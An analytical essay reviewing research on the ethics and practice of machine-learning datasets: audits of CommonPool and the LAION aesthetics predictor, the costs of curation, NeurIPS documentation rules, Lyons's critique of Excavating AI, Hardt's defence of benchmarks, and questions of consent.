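Hong and colleagues downloaded a random thousandth of CommonPool, 12.8 million image-text pairs, and used software to flag possible personal information. They checked the flagged items by hand because the software often mistook random numbers for identity documents. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. Each image in the sample represents about a thousand in the full dataset, so even rare finds imply large totals. They estimate that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images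 of the résumés of people with a public online presence, and that the face detector missed at least 100 million real faces.

Face blurring fails to protect privacy in practice. The auditors found 142 pairs that linked a full name to a person's religion, race or sexual orientation, and 139 of those included a face. The detector missed 20 of these faces, which left them unblurred beside the people's names. Blurring would not have hidden the identities of the other 119 people either, as long as the caption named them.

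This audit contains the clearest acknowledgement of Denton's work. Hong and colleagues include the ImageNet history among studies of the values, politics and histories of datasets, and write that they are "inspired by these critiques". They also draw on a 2024 framework by Mark Díaz, Denton and three others for assessing how people are represented in unstructured data such as images. The auditors describe their examination of who appears in CommonPool as further exploring the framework's first component. This influence was limited, since their categories of sensitive information came largely from privacy law, and they credit earlier audits, including the 2023 study of LAION, for their approach to inspecting the data.

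Another connection is Jamie Morgenstern, the last author of the CommonPool audit, who also co-wrote the original datasheets paper. CommonPool's makers had published a datasheet warning that the dataset very likely contained sensitive information. They intended it for academic research but released the list of links under a licence that permits commercial use. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, of which CommonPool is the largest part, more than two million times. The datasheet's warning therefore did little to contain the risk.

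### A history of LAION's taste

In January 2026, Taylor and colleagues released the study that looks most like Denton's own work. It examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive an image is. LAION used the model to select about 1.2 billion images from LAION-5B, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on those images.

The auditors first tested which images the predictor rates highly. They ran it on 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but none came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In LAION's own data, images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to reach the cut-off, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were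 less likely.

Then they reconstructed how the predictor was made, using code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted video that they found through an old chat message. Christoph Schuhmann, the German high school teacher who founded LAION, had built it alone and made choices about the training data based on what Schuhmann called "subjective taste". About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography contest site, where members had rated them. Another 34% were computer-generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts. The last 6% were pictures of logos, rated by 18 people.

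This plausibly explains a preference for realistic photographs and landscapes, but Taylor and colleagues did not test it by retraining the predictor on other people's ratings. The taste of Western photographers is also a weaker explanation for the Japanese prints. The auditors point to a long Western fascination with Asian art. They may be right, but that explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any result.

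Taylor and colleagues ask questions similar to those in the ImageNet history, but they do not cite it. They credit their method of working from documentary traces to R. Stuart Geiger and David Ribes, and the case for combining audits with ethnography to the anthropologist Nick Seaver. They do cite two other papers that Denton co-wrote, one on AI and non-Western art and one on the assumptions behind benchmarks. So they knew some of Denton's work, but these citations give no reason to think that they took their method from it.

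## Is the work impractical or too political?

One could easily object that nobody can afford the care this research asks for, or that its politics determine its conclusions in advance. Most of the critics discussed below wrote about similar work. Only Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht addressed one of Denton's own papers, and they broadly supported it. None of these critics fully argues that the care is too expensive, but a sceptical dataset maker could do so with simple arithmetic.

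### What careful data would cost

If people spent one second looking at each of the five billion image-text pairs in LAION-5B, the work would take about 1.4 million hours, or nearly 700 working years. At $25 an hour, the rate in the CrowdWorkSheets example, it would cost about $35 million. LAION had estimated that $5,000 would add a billion pairs, so collecting five billion would cost about $25,000. Checking the pairs would therefore cost over a thousand times as much as collecting them, and one second is too short to judge whether a caption is fair.

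In their survey, Paullada, Denton and colleagues concede that manual audits cannot keep up as datasets grow. They give the example of the artist Everest Pipkin, who spent hundreds of hours watching an entire MIT video dataset and found footage of assault and death.

Sampling solves part of the problem. If a fraction p of the items is bad, a random sample of about 3/p items has a 95% chance of including at least one bad item, however large the dataset. For a fault that affects one item in a thousand, 3,000 items are enough. But the abuse images in LAION-5B made up roughly one in five million items, so a random sample would need about 15 million items for the same chance. A small random sample can therefore reveal a common fault, but it can't rule out rare and serious ones.

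Software can also do some of the checking. Paullada and colleagues describe a tool, REVISE, that helped researchers notice that annotators had labelled people as men even when they appeared too small for anyone to tell their gender. People still have to decide whether such a pattern is an error, an injustice or both.

In their survey, Paullada and colleagues mainly reply that cost is a reason to collect less data, which works only if a smaller dataset is good enough for the task. They admit that careful datasets would take more time, money and effort, but call this a "small price to pay" given the lives at stake. The added expense is awkward for Denton's group, which had complained that defining fairness as having enough data favours the firms that already hold the most. Those firms are often also the ones that can best afford expensive data.

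A datasheet has the same number of questions whether it describes a thousand images or a billion. Reviewing the answers is also manageable. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, needed about an hour per dataset once they had practised. At that rate, checking each of the 1,995 submissions to the track in 2025 twice would have taken its 2,680 reviewers about an hour and a half each. Writing good answers takes longer, especially for a team that kept no records while building the dataset.

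NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers after its 2025 decisions, and 851 authors replied. Of these, 82% said hosting had gone smoothly, while 16% reported difficulties, often with datasets of a terabyte or more. The hosting and metadata rules were rated effective or very effective at improving quality standards by 63%. But the 2025 rules required only basic Croissant files, which hosting sites largely generate, so the survey provides little evidence about the longer, more reflective documents that Denton and their collaborators proposed. NeurIPS also did not report the answers of accepted and rejected authors separately.

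### Do the forms change anything?

Two teams studied what authors wrote in the track's first three years, when NeurIPS required documentation but did not specify its form. Both teams want more documentation, and neither was criticizing Denton.

Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) read 238 dataset papers for *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*. They found datasheets for 48% of the papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023. The true figures may be higher, because the team did not count datasheets that authors had posted elsewhere. Only 40% of the papers discussed ethics or possible harm. Of the 41 papers that used crowdworkers, 13 did not name the platform, so readers cannot look into the workers' conditions.

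Bhardwaj and colleagues scored dataset documentation against 18 criteria, most of them drawn from library and archival practice. They used the first 30 datasets to develop and test their method. The main results come from another 30, ten from each year, each scored by two people. All 30 had adequate explanations of their purpose. The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards, and the worst met 39%.

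The median score fell from 78% in 2021 to 61% in 2023, and the share of datasets with a structured document such as a datasheet fell from 80% to 50%. But with ten datasets a year, that second drop is from eight datasets to five. A gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if nothing had changed, and the larger sample of Wu and colleagues shows no steady decline. It is safer to conclude that documentation did not visibly improve as NeurIPS tightened its rules over these years.

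All 30 datasets failed two criteria, the environmental footprint of making the data, which nobody had measured, and "context awareness". To pass the second, researchers had to include a positionality statement describing how their background may affect their work. A team could discuss its dataset's cultural limits at length and still fail. The result therefore shows that machine learning researchers don't write positionality statements, but not that they ignore context. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves warn that documentation can turn into box-ticking.

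Neither study tested whether datasheets lead to better data or less harm. CommonPool's datasheet included a warning about sensitive information, and people downloaded the data anyway. A proper test would compare teams that answered the datasheet questions before collecting data with similar teams that did not. Until someone runs such a test, it remains unproven whether datasheets help or change nothing.

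The other reply to the charge concerns incentives. In *Preview of "Data and its (dis)contents"*, a short commentary published on the same day as the survey, Vincent and Hecht (2021) praised it but suggested that moral arguments would have limited effect. They wanted researchers to study the incentives behind poor data practices and find evidence-backed ways to change them. Paullada and colleagues had also called for new incentives and welcomed the NeurIPS track, so the two papers differ in emphasis.

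Events at NeurIPS mostly support Vincent and Hecht. Few authors filled in the optional RAI fields, despite years of published arguments for disclosure. The 2026 rule making the fields compulsory should raise completion rates, since Vanschoren and colleagues announced that reviewers would see a flag on submissions without them. But the track's validator checks only that a file is complete and correctly formatted, so an answer like "no known biases" would presumably pass.

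### Does the theory decide the answer?

Denton's group was open about its commitments. They adopted Foucault's method and wrote that datasets bear the marks of a "matrix of power". They drew a parallel with the cells that a researcher took, without her knowledge, from Henrietta Lacks, a Black cancer patient who died in 1951. They also proposed "studying up", or researching people who hold power instead of those subject to it.

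A sceptic could answer that researchers who start from this view will find power wherever they look. They can treat a dataset paper's praise of scale as evidence of its makers' values, and its failure to mention care for workers as evidence of a "silenced" value. It is hard to imagine a paper that would count against the theory, and anyone who interprets a few famous texts can choose ones that fit.

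The closest published criticism is Michael Lyons's critique of *Excavating AI*, the essay by Crawford and Paglen that largely motivated Denton's programme. Lyons helped make JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions, which Crawford and Paglen used as their model example of a training set. They wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognize emotions, and that it assumed, among other things, that there are exactly six emotions plus a neutral state.

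In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) replied that almost all of this was false. The team planned JAFFE in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception, and trained no machine learning system in that project. Sixty observers rated the pictures for each of six expressions, and a note supplied with the data warned that expressions are always mixtures. Lyons accused Crawford and Paglen of inventing "implied claims" to refute them.

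In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons objects that Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen treated scraped datasets and ones made with volunteers' consent as a single category. Lyons also points out that they exhibited the JAFFE women's faces without the women's permission. Lyons has an obvious stake in the dispute, but shares their broader concerns about surveillance, and the documentation supports Lyons's account of JAFFE's purpose.

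Yet JAFFE's later history fits Denton's argument rather well. Other researchers adopted it as a benchmark. Lyons's collaborator on the first such study wanted to claim that a neural network recognized expressions better than people do, but Lyons vetoed this because it misread the ratings. By 2007 Lyons was publicly questioning the value of competing for better scores on such datasets. Users had lost sight of the makers' purpose and warnings, which is what Denton's group means by calling datasets infrastructure.

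Lyons advises critics to read a dataset's documentation and then ask its makers about it. Denton's group planned to do both, and to do some of the reading without preset themes, but the interviews were apparently never published, so the ImageNet history can still be criticized for leaving out the makers' own accounts. The quantitative studies are less open to this complaint, because anyone can recode the 114 papers in the study of dataset makers' values, and the data could have shown benchmark concentration falling rather than rising.

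The group responds to the charge of being too political by arguing that dataset makers cannot avoid value judgements, even if they leave them unstated. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna argue that computer vision researchers have no established habit of reflecting on their values, so nobody knew which values their datasets contained. In one example from the survey, researchers who built pornography detectors mostly looked for thin, nude, female bodies with little hair. Their software had to apply some definition of pornography, even though they may never have debated what it is.

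Researchers who don't use critical theory have reached a similar view. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), all at Google or DeepMind, argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that every benchmark expresses a judgement about what matters and may bias the field's progress. This supports the group's premise that values are always present, but it doesn't show that dataset makers chose badly or served the powerful. A general-purpose dataset, for instance, may be a sensible choice for a small team with many users. To criticize that choice, the group needs to do more than call the alternatives "silenced".

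Many of the findings can be stated without political vocabulary. The survey reports that models can do well on reading comprehension tests even after researchers remove the part of the input that should contain the answer. After researchers reshuffled another test, on questions about images, to make it harder to game, others found that randomly generated answers did well on it. By 2026 engineers treated such problems as routine. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for engineering models, lists known failures that it tries to avoid, including leaked test data, rankings that depend on the choice of tasks, and the optimization of a single number.

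### What benchmarks get right

A more serious challenge comes from Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, who does not single out Denton. Hardt wrote a 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In the essay, Hardt lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including narrow research goals, biased portrayals of people and exploited annotators, and writes, "All of this is true." Hardt argues that benchmarks worked anyway because the ranking of models mostly stays the same from one dataset to another, even though their scores change.

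Some of the best evidence comes from the rebuilt ImageNet, which Denton's survey cites against the original's labels but which also supports the other side. In one version of the new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), each of the top 13 models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. Other researchers went further and built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order.

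Hardt's group also has a technical argument against costly labelling. According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a team with unreliable annotators does best to collect one label per item. Suppose that a task has two possible labels, annotators err at random 20% of the time, and the team can pay for 3,000 labels:

- With one label per item, it can test 3,000 items. The errors shrink the measured gap between two models to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its true size.
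- With three labels per item and a majority vote, the error rate falls to 10.4%, so 79% of the gap survives. But the team can test only 1,000 items, which makes chance fluctuations √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large. Relative to them, the gap is worth 0.79 / 1.73 ≈ 0.46, against 0.60 with single labels.

This assumes that every item has a correct answer and that errors are random. CrowdWorkSheets mainly addresses cases where neither is true. In those cases, giving each item a single label makes a minority's judgement look like noise, and the benchmark will tend to favour models whose outputs match the majority's judgement.

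Hardt's evidence does show that progress on a few benchmarks was not confined to those benchmarks, at least for the image models of the 2010s. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI systems tests designed for humans, accepts this for models trained on the same data and compared on related tasks. Hardt sets similar limits. Language models learn from different collections of web text, so one may have seen more material resembling the test, although fine-tuning all of them on the same task data can correct for this. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

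A stable ranking also doesn't show that a system is good enough for everyone it affects. Suppose model A is right 95% of the time for most people but 60% of the time for a minority that makes up a tenth of the data, while model B is right 90% of the time for both groups. A scores 91.5% overall and B scores 90%, so A should rank higher on every large dataset with the same mix of people.

### Scale and consent

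Denton's survey has aged less well on scale. In 2021, Denton, Paullada and their colleagues wrote that people had "mythologized" the benefits of enormous datasets for making models more general. Companies have since trained language models on web text with minimal curation, and according to Hardt, these models can attempt almost any task and are surpassing the people who evaluate them. Web data may have other faults, but it did help make models more general. This also weakens the advice to collect less data, because a developer who follows it may get a worse model.

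The success of these models does not establish that developers were entitled to the data. The survey describes a diabetes dataset that the US National Institutes of Health collected from the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous community. Researchers have used it thousands of times as a practice exercise, often for algorithms unrelated to diabetes, while taking part in research did not significantly reduce the disease in the community. The dataset may rank algorithms very well, but that does not justify its use to the people whose data it contains. An open licence is not enough either, because it covers copyright and does not show that the person in a photograph agreed to its use.

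Lyons agrees with Denton's co-authors here and insists that consent must come before use. The practical objection is also strongest here, because nobody could ask permission from everyone pictured in five billion images. Requiring consent would mean giving up datasets like LAION-5B, at least where they show people, and accepting somewhat less capable models.
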